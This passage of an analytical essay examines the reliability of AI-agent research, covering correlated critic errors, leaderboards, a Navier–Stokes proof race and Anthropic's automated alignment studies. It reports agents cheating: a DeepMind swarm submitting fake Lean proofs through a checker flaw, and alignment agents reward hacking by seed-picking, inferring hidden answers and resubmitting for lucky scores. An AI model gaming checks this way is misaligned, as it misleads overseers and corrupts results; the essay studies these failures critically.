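To check the ratings, Gottweis and colleagues tried the system on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Answers with higher ratings were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct 78.4% of the time. On open research goals, the ratings rose as the system used more computing, and in a small comparison, experts tended to prefer its proposals to those of other models. Laboratory tests supported some of its suggestions, including drugs that might treat a form of leukemia.

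These results suggest the whole system is useful, but they don't show how much the tournament contributed. Rising Elo ratings are weak evidence, because the same family of models proposes the hypotheses and judges them. The system could just be getting better at producing ideas that its own models rate highly.

Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected ratings of AI-generated ideas from 6,749 scientists, each of whom judged ideas derived from their own papers. Automated judges, including leading models, agreed only weakly with the scientists. A small model trained on the scientists' ratings did up to 27% better than the leading models, so at least part of the disagreement can be fixed. But even a judge that agrees with scientists may only be predicting what they find plausible, so the co-scientist's hypotheses still need experiments.

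### Why a copy makes a poor critic

An AI author makes some errors by accident, such as misreading a number, and others because it has learned something false. A critic that is another copy of the same model has a good chance of catching the accidental errors, but it will probably miss the others because it learned the same false things and will find the same arguments convincing.

Suppose an AI author makes 100 errors, of which 50 are accidents and 50 are misconceptions, and a copy of the author catches 80% of the accidents and none of the misconceptions. One copy leaves 60 errors. Five copies leave about 50, and adding more cannot reduce the number below 50. Now suppose the second critic is a different model that shares half of the author's misconceptions and catches 80% of all other errors. Together with one copy, it leaves 32 errors.

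The similarity of different models' errors is therefore important. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of benchmark questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that mistakes become more alike as models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble themselves. The panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* fits this pattern.

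There is less evidence about research papers. At Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, three models from different companies reviewed 253 submissions. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correlation of 0.48 between two reviewers' scores. Good reviewers should agree about good papers, so this figure doesn't measure how correlated their errors are.

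Scores at the conference also depended heavily on which model reviewed the papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Gemini's review called one paper "technically flawless," while the human reviewer suspected that it reported only the favorable results. On the 79 papers that a human expert also scored, Gemini's scores differed from the expert's by 2.73 points on average, compared with 0.91 for GPT-5. Using different models as critics therefore isn't enough to catch unreliable research if one of them approves nearly every paper.

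None of these studies measures how often a critic misses an error because it runs on the same model as the author. Zhang and colleagues' reviews would be a good place to start, since each agent reviewed its own papers and the other agents' papers, and human inspectors had checked all the papers.

### When critics help

Luo and colleagues' detection rates give a rough idea of what a critic could do for a whole literature. In the earlier example, testing 1,000 hypotheses produced 80 true findings and 45 false ones, for a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.64. Suppose that the false findings came from flaws of the kind Luo and colleagues studied, and that journals dropped every finding the critic flagged:

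| Critic | True findings kept | False findings kept | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 45 | 0.64 |
| Reads the paper only | 45 | 24 | 0.65 |
| Also reads logs and code | 56 | 10 | 0.85 |

When the critic reads only the paper, it rejects nearly half of the findings, and the rest are no more trustworthy than the full set. Giving it the logs and code does make the remaining findings more trustworthy, but it still rejects 24 true ones. An editor could keep most of those by investigating flagged findings instead of rejecting them outright, if somebody has time to do so.

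In the original example, however, the false findings came from chance. An honest study with an unlucky result has no flaw in its logs, so only new data can expose the error. For research that runs entirely on computers, an AI critic can often produce that data itself. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a project in which hundreds of agents reviewed each other's studies, and concludes that they were reliable checkers when they ran the code. Most of the experiments involved small open models, so other agents could rerun them. In the project's first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also publicly corrected their own claims before publication, which suggests that catching errors doesn't always require a rival.

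Rivalry could still motivate critics to look harder, and rivals from different companies are somewhat less likely than copies of the same model to share the author's misconceptions. But a laboratory racing to be first has good reasons not to show competitors its code and logs. Competition alone may therefore produce critics who are eager to find errors but can see only the manuscript, the condition in which AI critics have done worst.

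## Agent swarms, open contests and races between laboratories

Critics can fail even when they see all the evidence. In a swarm that Google DeepMind ran in 2026, every agent could read every proof the checker had accepted. About a quarter of the agents worked out that many were fake. They filed complaints, warned their peers and stopped work in protest, but the fake proofs stayed in place.

### A swarm that cheated

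Davide Paglieri and five colleagues describe the run in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. They wanted to see how a swarm collaborates and hadn't set out to study cheating, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. tbreak reports that all 100 agents ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro and had the same core instructions, which described them as peers at a scientific conference. Each had a randomly chosen mathematical specialty.

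The agents had to prove 71 mathematical statements written in Lean, which ranged from easy exercises to open conjectures. They had a public message board, private messages and a shared library, where the system automatically published every accepted proof. Their instructions required genuine proofs and warned that any attempt to get around the checker would be detected and earn no credit, but in practice only the checker enforced this.

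The agents had instructions to collaborate, but the rules created a priority race. The first accepted submission locked a problem permanently, so any other agent working on that problem had wasted its effort.

The swarm legitimately solved 37 problems in the first 57 minutes. Then an agent called prover-theta worked around a bug that made the checker misread its answer, which was arguably a fair repair, and noticed a much bigger flaw. The checker confirmed that the theorem's text was unchanged and that the proof compiled, but not that the theorem still meant what the organizers intended. Prover-theta recorded the exploit in its notes as a breakthrough. Within 27 minutes, the checker had accepted the swarm's fake proofs for the other 34 problems.

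The share of accepted results that were true therefore fell from 100% to 52% in less than half an hour. The pace alone should have looked suspicious, because the swarm was getting through problems about twice as fast as before, even though it had presumably done the easier ones first.

The library did most of the spreading. Agents that opened it to learn good technique found the fake proofs, worked out the trick and copied it into their own notes. Later they also passed it on in messages. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 472*, gives the shares of the four groups that emerged:

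| Group | Share of agents | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Hesitated at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to use it and tried to stop it |
| Unaware solvers | 62% | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Fourteen agents produced all 34 fake solutions. Nearly two thirds of the 38 agents that knew about the trick refused to use it, whereas almost every agent in Vaid's main experiment copied a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid's agents had no honest way to pass, which may explain part of the difference.

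In their notes, the agents that converted to cheating gave several reasons for changing their minds. One had feared a warning that cheaters would lose credit, but it saw fake proofs enter the library without penalty and decided that the warning "now appears to be a bluff." Another wrote about an "ethical dilemma," then sped up its cheating as the remaining problems ran out. A third tried to beat the cheaters "with math alone" but gave up after they repeatedly claimed problems it was working on.

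The last two are the most direct evidence so far that a priority race can push research agents into cheating. But there were only five converts, and an agent's written reasons may not be what caused its behavior. The nine exploiters needed no such push, and Vaid's agents copied cheats with no prize at stake. Based on the numbers, I think the flaw mattered more than the race, but Paglieri and colleagues would have needed a matching swarm without the first-come rule to measure how much the race added.

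### Why the protests failed

The whistleblowers tried nearly everything they could. Prover-beta audited the library, told three peers that they had been "swindled," filed bug reports and said it would prove nothing more until the organizers restored integrity. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw on its own test file, declined to use it, posted a public warning and quit. Prover-phi guessed that the run was a test of the agents' honesty and asked the organizers to take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. Several whistleblowers and even some converts proposed technical fixes, including a check that each proof matched the original statement.

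The agents sent their complaints through a feedback channel that they thought led to the organizers, but the researchers only looked at it after the run. The agents also could not dispute a result, remove a fake proof from the library or penalize a cheater. Most of the swarm was still unaware of the problem when the last conjecture was claimed.

Boycotting and quitting also do little to deter cheating in a priority race. An honest agent that stops proving theorems only leaves more of them for the cheaters, unlike a striking worker, whose absence hurts an employer who needs the work.

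Paglieri and colleagues call the episode "a failure of institutional design, not of normative capacity." They argue that checkers would need patching endlessly, and that swarms need ways to settle disputes and punish offenders. They may be right in the long run, but the check the whistleblowers proposed would have blocked this trick without any need for punishment.

The Next Web argues that cutting off communication would have removed the audit without preventing the cheating. This seems only partly right. Prover-theta found the flaw alone, but others learned it from the library, and Vaid's experiments suggest that seeing a working method accounts for much of the copying.

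The order of events also has a simple statistical explanation. Suppose an attempt on an easy problem has a 20% chance of producing a real proof and a 0.1% chance of producing a fake one that the checker accepts. Then 99.5% of the accepted proofs are real. On a hard problem, where the chance of a real proof is 0.05% and the chance of an accepted fake is still 0.1%, only a third of the accepted proofs are real. A race that removes each problem once someone solves it leaves the hard ones until last, so its results become less reliable even if neither the agents nor the checker changes.

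Both news reports say the behavior recurred in independent runs, so it wasn't a fluke. It could still depend on this model, this checker or the first-come rule.

### A contest with two thousand entries

Parameter Golf, an eight-week machine-learning contest run by OpenAI, also combined open sharing with a public ranking, but people checked the winners. Entrants built language models to predict held-out text as well as possible. Each model and its training code had to fit into 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight high-end chips. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions from over 1,000 participants, the vast majority of whom mentioned using coding agents.

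Good ideas spread quickly because entrants could read and build on each other's submissions. One successful entry combined improvements from at least two earlier entries and then got a deeper model to work. Another extended an earlier entrant's method for compressing a trained model. Many submissions made only small changes to the leading entries at the time. This helped refine strong ideas but gave the organizers many near-duplicates to read.

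Bad ideas spread in the same way, since agents sometimes copied a submission that broke the rules but got an unusually good score, and continued in the same direction. OpenAI doesn't say how many did so. Unlike the fake proofs, some of these entries may have been honest mistakes, because the line between permitted and forbidden techniques was hard to see. For example, a model was allowed to learn from the test text, but only from passages on which it had already been scored. Learning from a passage first would have defeated the purpose of the test.

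On some days the organizers received hundreds of submissions, too many to inspect by hand, so they used Codex to build a bot that flagged suspicious ones for people to review. Participants also made tools that helped newcomers check whether their entries followed the rules. OpenAI reproduced every entry on the record leaderboard and confirmed that each one beat the existing record when its author submitted it.

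This is a sensible use of scarce attention, because a false record misleads everyone who builds on it, while few people will rely on the entry in 900th place. But rerunning a program shows only that it gets the reported score, so someone still had to judge whether the method was legitimate.

OpenAI also ran a separate track for experimental ideas, where the judges cared more about whether an approach was technically interesting than about its score. Half of the entries on that track's leaderboard still beat OpenAI's simple baseline model.

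### Rivals who have to share

EinsteinArena is a website where agents compete on open mathematical problems. In *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) describe its three main parts: a public verifier for each problem, a leaderboard and a discussion forum. Any agent can download the verifier and the best solutions so far. To take first place, an agent has to beat the leader by a minimum margin, so it can't win with a negligible numerical improvement.

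The site's best-known result concerns the kissing number, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. The number is 12 in three dimensions and unknown in 11, though any valid arrangement sets a lower bound. The best bound in 11 dimensions stood at 582 for about 40 years, then rose to 592, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593.

Agents on EinsteinArena looked for a way to arrange 594 spheres without overlap. The verifier added up the overlaps, so a score of zero meant success. Several agents spent a long time refining an arrangement that scored 0.156. Then the entrant alpha_omega_agents found a different one that scored 0.0119, and its rivals began improving that instead. The agent KawaiiCorgi replaced the scoring function with a smoother one that was easier to optimize and reduced the remaining error from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁵⁰. It found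 that the numbers describing the arrangement were nearly all close to whole numbers, rounded them and got an exact solution. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the method to 604 spheres.

The organizers had to repair the verifier along the way. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, so it can't distinguish a tiny overlap from none, and a near miss could have passed as a record. They raised the precision to 80 digits and used exact arithmetic for whole-number solutions. They report that they often had to strengthen verifiers against invalid solutions and numerical errors, because agents were "optimizing aggressively against the scoring function."

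By May 2026, agents had set 11 new records on the site's 15 problems, by Bianchi and colleagues' count. They describe all 11 as better than any earlier human or AI result, but they also say that people already had much better solutions to one problem, related to the distribution of prime numbers. Some of the other improvements are tiny, such as a change in the seventh decimal place for packing circles into a rectangle.

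The kissing-number result is more reliable because anyone can check the 604 points. *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) later reported exact 604-point arrangements from another multi-agent system, along with theorems about their structure. The theorems probably add more than the repeated result, because they help explain why such arrangements exist.

EinsteinArena rewards agents for beating each other, but the record depended on agents sharing information that helped their rivals. Bianchi and colleagues point out this tension and ask whether a leaderboard also encourages agents to chase quick gains. The rules remove much of the tension by automatically publishing the best solutions, so an agent can't take the lead without revealing what it found, although it can keep its reasoning private.

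### Why a winning score is usually too high

Luck inflates the winning score on a leaderboard even when every entrant is honest. With 50 equally good entrants, the winning score exceeds the winner's true performance by about 2.2 standard deviations on average.

Suppose 50 programs, each of which would answer 70% of all possible questions correctly, take a test of 1,000 questions. The standard deviation of each program's score is about 1.4 percentage points. The winner will score about 73.3% on average, but should fall back to 70% on a new set of questions.

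Entrants usually differ in quality, so the winner is probably better than average. But if quality varies as much as luck does, about half of the winner's lead over the average entrant is due to luck.

The winner's score is overstated less when entries share their errors, since identical entries would all be lucky or unlucky together. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.46 between overall scores in one family of related models. With 50 such entries, the overstatement would be about 1.7 standard deviations, compared with 2.2 for independent entries. This is one of the few ways that similarity among AI agents makes results more trustworthy.

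Readers often can't make this correction because they don't know how many entries there were. Yang and Chen cite evidence that Meta privately tested 27 variants of a model on one public ranking, then released the best. They calculate that 27 related variants call for as much extra caution as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. An agent can produce far more than 27 variants overnight.

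Many rankings are unreliable even without hidden attempts. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighboring models on a popular leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to be good evidence that the higher-ranked model was better. Some of the higher-ranked models may have been better, but the test had too few questions to establish it.

The remedy is to test the winner again on new data. Rerunning an entry on the same test text, as OpenAI did, exposes a lucky training run but not a method that happens to suit that text. An exact verifier avoids the problem, because whether an arrangement of 604 spheres is valid doesn't depend on how many attempts failed before it.

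Leaderboards select for cheating as well as luck. Suppose each entry independently has a 2% chance of exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and any entry that does so beats every honest one. In a contest with 50 entries, there is a 64% chance that a cheating entry wins. With 2,000 entries, a cheating entry is virtually certain to win, which is another reason to check the top of a leaderboard most carefully.

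### The race for Navier–Stokes

Companies raced to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, where far more was at stake than a leaderboard ranking. OpenAI's main rivals were two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who describe their work as a personal collaboration. They used several companies' models, including OpenAI's.

| 2026 | Buckmaster and Alpöge | OpenAI |
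|---|---|---|
| August 15 | Obtain a proof for the Euler equations | |
| August 22 | Finish checking it in Lean | |
| September 1 | | Hears rumors and launches its agents |
| September 5 | | Agents reach a Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | Talk with OpenAI | Finishes the Lean check and contacts its rivals |
| September 7 | Release their results | |
| September 8 | | Releases its proof |

The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. They are easier to make "blow up," meaning the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Both teams' main results in September concerned a fluid pushed by a smooth outside force.

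OpenAI started its effort because of a rumor that Buckmaster and Alpöge had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. It learned only after finishing its own proof that their result was about the Euler equations. Structural biologists likewise overestimate how likely a rival is to beat them. In OpenAI's case, the mistake sped up the solution of a famous problem, at a computing cost that OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck put at several million dollars.

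OpenAI got a variety of approaches by assigning them to its agents, without needing the agents to compete with each other. It told some groups to prove that solutions to the fluid equations always stay smooth and others to prove that they can blow up. After about 100 agents solved a version of the Euler problem in roughly 50 hours, OpenAI moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. In directing the work centrally, it acted much like Kitcher's philosopher-monarch.

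Lean checked every step, so haste didn't make the results false. People still have to check the formal statement, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* points out, but in this case they could compare it with an official version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, had published four precise statements, and OpenAI proved two of them. A proof of any one was enough to settle the problem.

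Those two statements allow an outside force, and Scientific American reported that some mathematicians might consider this a loophole. The disagreement was about the theorem's value, not its truth. It ended in November, when Tao (2026) announced in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Buckmaster and Alpöge had proved blowup without any force.

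The rush did more harm to the writing. Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks making an AI-generated proof readable, and the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that outside events made them publish far earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologized for one of the papers and called it "AI slop." By November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had produced a readable proof for the Euler equations with no external force. Much as Hill and Stein found with proteins, someone had to do the careful work later, but here the first version was already correct.

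### Who deserves the credit

Lean can't show who had an idea first. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster had put drafts of the work into Codex and asked OpenAI whether its model had been trained on them. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It considers it unlikely that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it can't rule this out. Buckmaster has said that he isn't making an accusation and has called for an independent investigation.

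The two sides also disagree about their private talks. Buckmaster says Bubeck wanted Alpöge left out as an author. Bubeck denies trying to take credit from Alpöge but has apologized for one remark, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. OpenAI recognizes the pair's priority on the forced Euler problem.

Both teams owed a great deal to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain who had spent years developing the general strategy and had already produced blowup with a rougher outside force. The priority rule would give them very little credit, although they had taken what Kitcher would call the less popular method, which few people had thought worth pursuing.

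The dispute could damage reliability indirectly. Tao told followers that even a rumor can now set off a huge AI effort to solve a problem before the original researchers have finished, and that this may lead mathematicians to keep promising ideas secret. The priority rule rewards scientists for sharing finished discoveries but not half-finished ideas. If a rival with thousands of agents can complete a half-finished idea within days, a researcher has good reason to hide it until it is finished, and colleagues lose the chance to find mistakes early.

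### The Fields medalists' objection

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, objected to the whole race. Tao (2026), who signed their declaration, published it in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medalists accept that AI can solve major problems, but say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

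Famous problems used to be a good proxy for progress in mathematics because people could rarely solve one without finding new ideas, which others then studied, simplified and eventually put into textbooks. The medalists fear that companies will keep producing answers without the rest of this process. They also complain that companies announce solutions too hastily to write them up properly, isolate the new methods or cite earlier work. In *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, Howlett links the declaration to the race among companies to demonstrate what their models can do.

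Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, and that their proofs are often cryptic and needlessly complicated. Somebody has to clean them up, but mathematicians get less credit for that than for the original discovery. A priority race makes this imbalance worse because it rewards only the discovery.

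Cohn also describes a healthier kind of rivalry. Maryna Viazovska won a Fields Medal partly for solving a problem that Cohn had worked on for years. Cohn would have liked to solve it first, but still benefited because her proof contained ideas that opened up new work.

*Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) challenges the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have long relied on theorems they haven't fully digested, and that what counts as understanding changes over time. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have rewarded people for the number of papers they produce. Doğan writes that it would be strange to build such institutions and then blame machines for being efficient.

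Doğan's point seems right, but it doesn't weaken the medalists' objection much, since a bad incentive does more damage when someone can respond to it a thousand times faster. Their objection is mostly about the value of results rather than their reliability, though, since a proof that nobody understands can still be true. Understanding matters more for reliability in fields without a proof checker, where researchers often notice an error because a result doesn't fit what they know.

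### What the verifier explains

Google DeepMind's swarm and OpenAI's both used Lean and worked at great speed. Nearly half of the accepted results from DeepMind's swarm were false, while OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was correct. The difference was in the checks around Lean. In DeepMind's swarm, an agent could change what a theorem meant, and the automatic filter meant to prevent this failed to catch it. For Navier–Stokes, specialists could compare the formal statement with one that the Clay Institute had published 26 years earlier, and OpenAI's rivals had a strong incentive to look for a mistake.

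Contests seem to need more human review when entrants control more of the test. On the kissing-number problem, entrants submit only a list of coordinates, which leaves them little room to cheat except through errors in the arithmetic. In Parameter Golf, they submitted whole programs that trained and ran a model, so the organizers had much more to inspect.

Four cases can't establish this as a general rule. They also differed in their models, their problems and how many people were watching, and nobody ran any of them without competition. A single case can still refute a claim that something never happens. The first swarm showed that forbidding agents to cheat isn't always enough, and the kissing-number record showed that rival agents can build on each other's work. Neither shows how often such things happen. Even if three independent swarms out of three had cheated, the true rate could plausibly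 be as low as 37%.

The cases that become public are also unusual. People could identify the 34 fake proofs because a proof is either valid or not. A swarm that made similar mistakes in cell biology might produce 34 plausible papers, and the mistakes would go unreported. The organizers of EinsteinArena chose problems with good verifiers, and Bianchi and colleagues say that their results don't yet establish how well the approach would work elsewhere. Most empirical research, including the alignment research that Anthropic has given to parallel agents, has to rely on weaker tests.

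## Parallel agents doing alignment research

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems behave as people intend. Their most important question is how a powerful model would act when it could cause serious harm. Nobody can safely test that directly, so they use substitutes such as honesty tests and simulated scenarios. In two studies from Anthropic, parallel agents tried to improve scores on substitutes like these. The agents shared their findings and were not rewarded for beating each other, but they were all working to raise the same score.

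### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers study a small version of this problem, called weak-to-strong supervision, by having a weak model teach a stronger one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used two small open models from the Qwen family, the student about eight times the size of the teacher. On the main task, the teacher guessed which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and the student had to learn from those guesses, many of them wrong. Success was the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR):

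PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (student's accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 65% has a PGR of 0.25.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours in total) and reached 0.97, which cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and could read a shared forum, copy the other agents' code and send predictions to a server that returned a score.

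The comparison favors the agents somewhat, because they began with the researchers' code and could invent new methods. But the agents also succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One method, with a PGR of 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the strong model already grouped similar examples.

### When agents converge on the same ideas

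Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents. In one, each agent started with a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using tools that inspect a model's internals or changing how much weight each training example gets. The other team got no directions and soon concentrated on a few approaches, mainly self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the undirected team still reached almost three times the human score but made much less progress than the directed team.

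To track this convergence, Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculated the entropy, a measure of variety. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is 3.2 bits. If six work on one family, two on another and one on a third, it is 1.2 bits, and if all nine work on the same family, it is zero. The directions prevented most of the convergence and produced, without competition, the spread of effort that Kitcher hoped to get from a prize.

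More detailed guidance made things worse. When Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, the pool itself was heavily skewed toward self-training, and agents used computing time on ideas that sounded good but didn't work.

An agent working alone can also narrow its search. In *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly edited a program that trains or prompts a model, keeping the edits that raised a score. Over 500 rounds, the agent kept changing different lines of code, but the number of distinct kinds of idea fell by 50% to 70%. By round 300, the gains in the score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests of related abilities. This gap widened as the range of ideas narrowed, although some gap is expected when the tests differ.

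Anthropic's later study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), found less reason to worry about convergence. Each team of five agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to fix one kind of bad behavior in a small model. For sycophancy, which means agreeing with users at the expense of the truth, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, yet scores kept rising. Across ten kinds of failure, teams that explored more widely didn't do better. Giving the five agents different human-written ideas to start from didn't help either.

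Several differences between the studies could explain this. Chen and colleagues' agents began with a shared survey of published methods, so they may have converged on a good approach rather than merely an obvious one. The directions assigned to those agents were also specific ideas rather than vague hints. Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so some of the difference they found could be due to chance. Convergence is probably most harmful when nobody yet knows which approach works.

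### Lucky seeds and other shortcuts

A number called the seed controls the randomness in training a model. In the weak-to-strong study, some agents ran the same method with many seeds, picked the model with the best test score, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process. Picking the best of many runs inflates the winning score, just as having many entrants does on a leaderboard. Because the server accepted unlimited submissions, the held-out test had in effect become part of the agents' development process, as Wen and colleagues concede.

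Other agents found patterns in the data that predicted the right answers without the teacher's help. Some inferred hidden answers from changes in their score. On the coding task, some ran the programs that the models were supposed to judge. The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and when they repaired one weakness, the agents found others. Anthropic says it detected the hacks and disqualified those entries.

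Limiting the number of submissions was effective against reward hacking only when the limit was extreme, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same hacks. So agents can start reward hacking without a rival, just from trying to raise a single score.

The best check on the 0.97 is therefore to test the methods on new data. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' best methods to datasets on checking mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting only the settings. The top method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still double the human baseline. The runner-up reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code.

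A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system and gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues say it had scored 0.78, so the trial is weak evidence about the method that scored 0.97. They suspect their setup was at fault, because they tried only one simple way of getting the model to state its preferences. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

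### Ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues built stronger protections into the later study. Before each experiment, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, which it couldn't change after seeing the results. A monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's answers. The score combined three to five public tests, and a method had to improve on all of them to score above zero. The study also included a held-out test that the agents never saw.

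The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out test. The improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly all also appeared in tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and another grades the response. Improvements that carry over in these ways are much better evidence than high scores on the tests the agents were optimizing for.

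The comparison with people is less informative. The 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in AI safety, submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours each and couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap, averaged over the best methods from several runs, and the human researchers closed 20%, averaged over all their ideas. But Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human idea. Chen and colleagues say they don't treat the exercise as a direct comparison, and suggest that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

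The check for side effects was also weak. Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if the model clearly got worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points usually passed. The models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and all ten passed. If the methods had no effect, scores would drop in all ten cases about once in 1,000 times, or somewhat more often because some cases share a baseline measurement. Anthropic's summary says that the fixes worked without degrading capabilities. Another version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, says more cautiously that the fixes "largely" preserved capabilities.

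In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent was trying to raise the Petri score directly, whereas the main experiments used Petri as an independent test, so some of the 65% may come from fitting the test.

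### Adding a leaderboard

Chen and colleagues' agents could see each other's results on a forum and a leaderboard. When the researchers removed the forum in one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%, which suggests that sharing helped, though a single run can't establish it. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents and relied partly on their written reasoning, so 2.4% is probably a minimum.

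*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a post by researchers at Arcadia Impact, describes runs with more explicit competition. Four to six Claude agents spent about 16 hours submitting results to a leaderboard, and each agent's best score counted. The researchers sometimes copied an agent's conversation and asked the copy whether it would behave differently without the competition. One agent had submitted more than ten near-identical entries because it thought the scores were mostly noise. Its copy said it would have stopped much sooner, and called the behavior "a competition/leaderboard artifact." In another run, an agent returned to real research for a while, but went back to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place.

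These answers are suggestive, but the question mentioned competition and may have prompted the explanation. A reader's comment on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a Claude agent that did much the same thing with no rivals. It had 20 submissions and knew its real goal was to do well on a hidden test, yet it spent the last 13 trying different seeds to improve its score on a different test. Competition may make agents more likely to gamble on lucky scores, but rewarding the best of many noisy attempts gives them a reason to do so even without rivals.

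In Arcadia's most successful run, the score turned out to be useless. The agents had to give a model a hidden behavior that would survive further training, and their first attempts already got top marks, so they designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a method that worked. A repeat of the run went much the same way. The researchers think the agents did better work because they couldn't work toward a higher score, although two runs of one task are weak evidence.

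### Why false positives may cost more

In most fields, later work exposes many false findings, and the main harm is the time wasted until then. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment can't rely on later correction. If a false finding convinces a laboratory that a dangerous model is safe, the laboratory may deploy it before anyone discovers the mistake. This could happen even if the research agents aren't trying to deceive anyone.

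The stakes affect how much evidence a laboratory should demand. Suppose that adopting a useless safety method costs nine times as much as rejecting a good one, and that a method works with probability p. Adopting it has an expected cost of 9 × (1 − p), and rejecting it has an expected cost of 1 × p. Adopting is better only when

p > 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9

so the laboratory should adopt the method only if it is more than 90% confident. The same reasoning applies to any decision in which the two possible mistakes have different costs, the subject of Elkan, in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

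This is a demanding standard. In the earlier example with 1,000 hypotheses, where 80 of the 125 positive findings are true, different kinds of evidence give these probabilities:

| Evidence that a method works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|
| One positive study | 0.64 |
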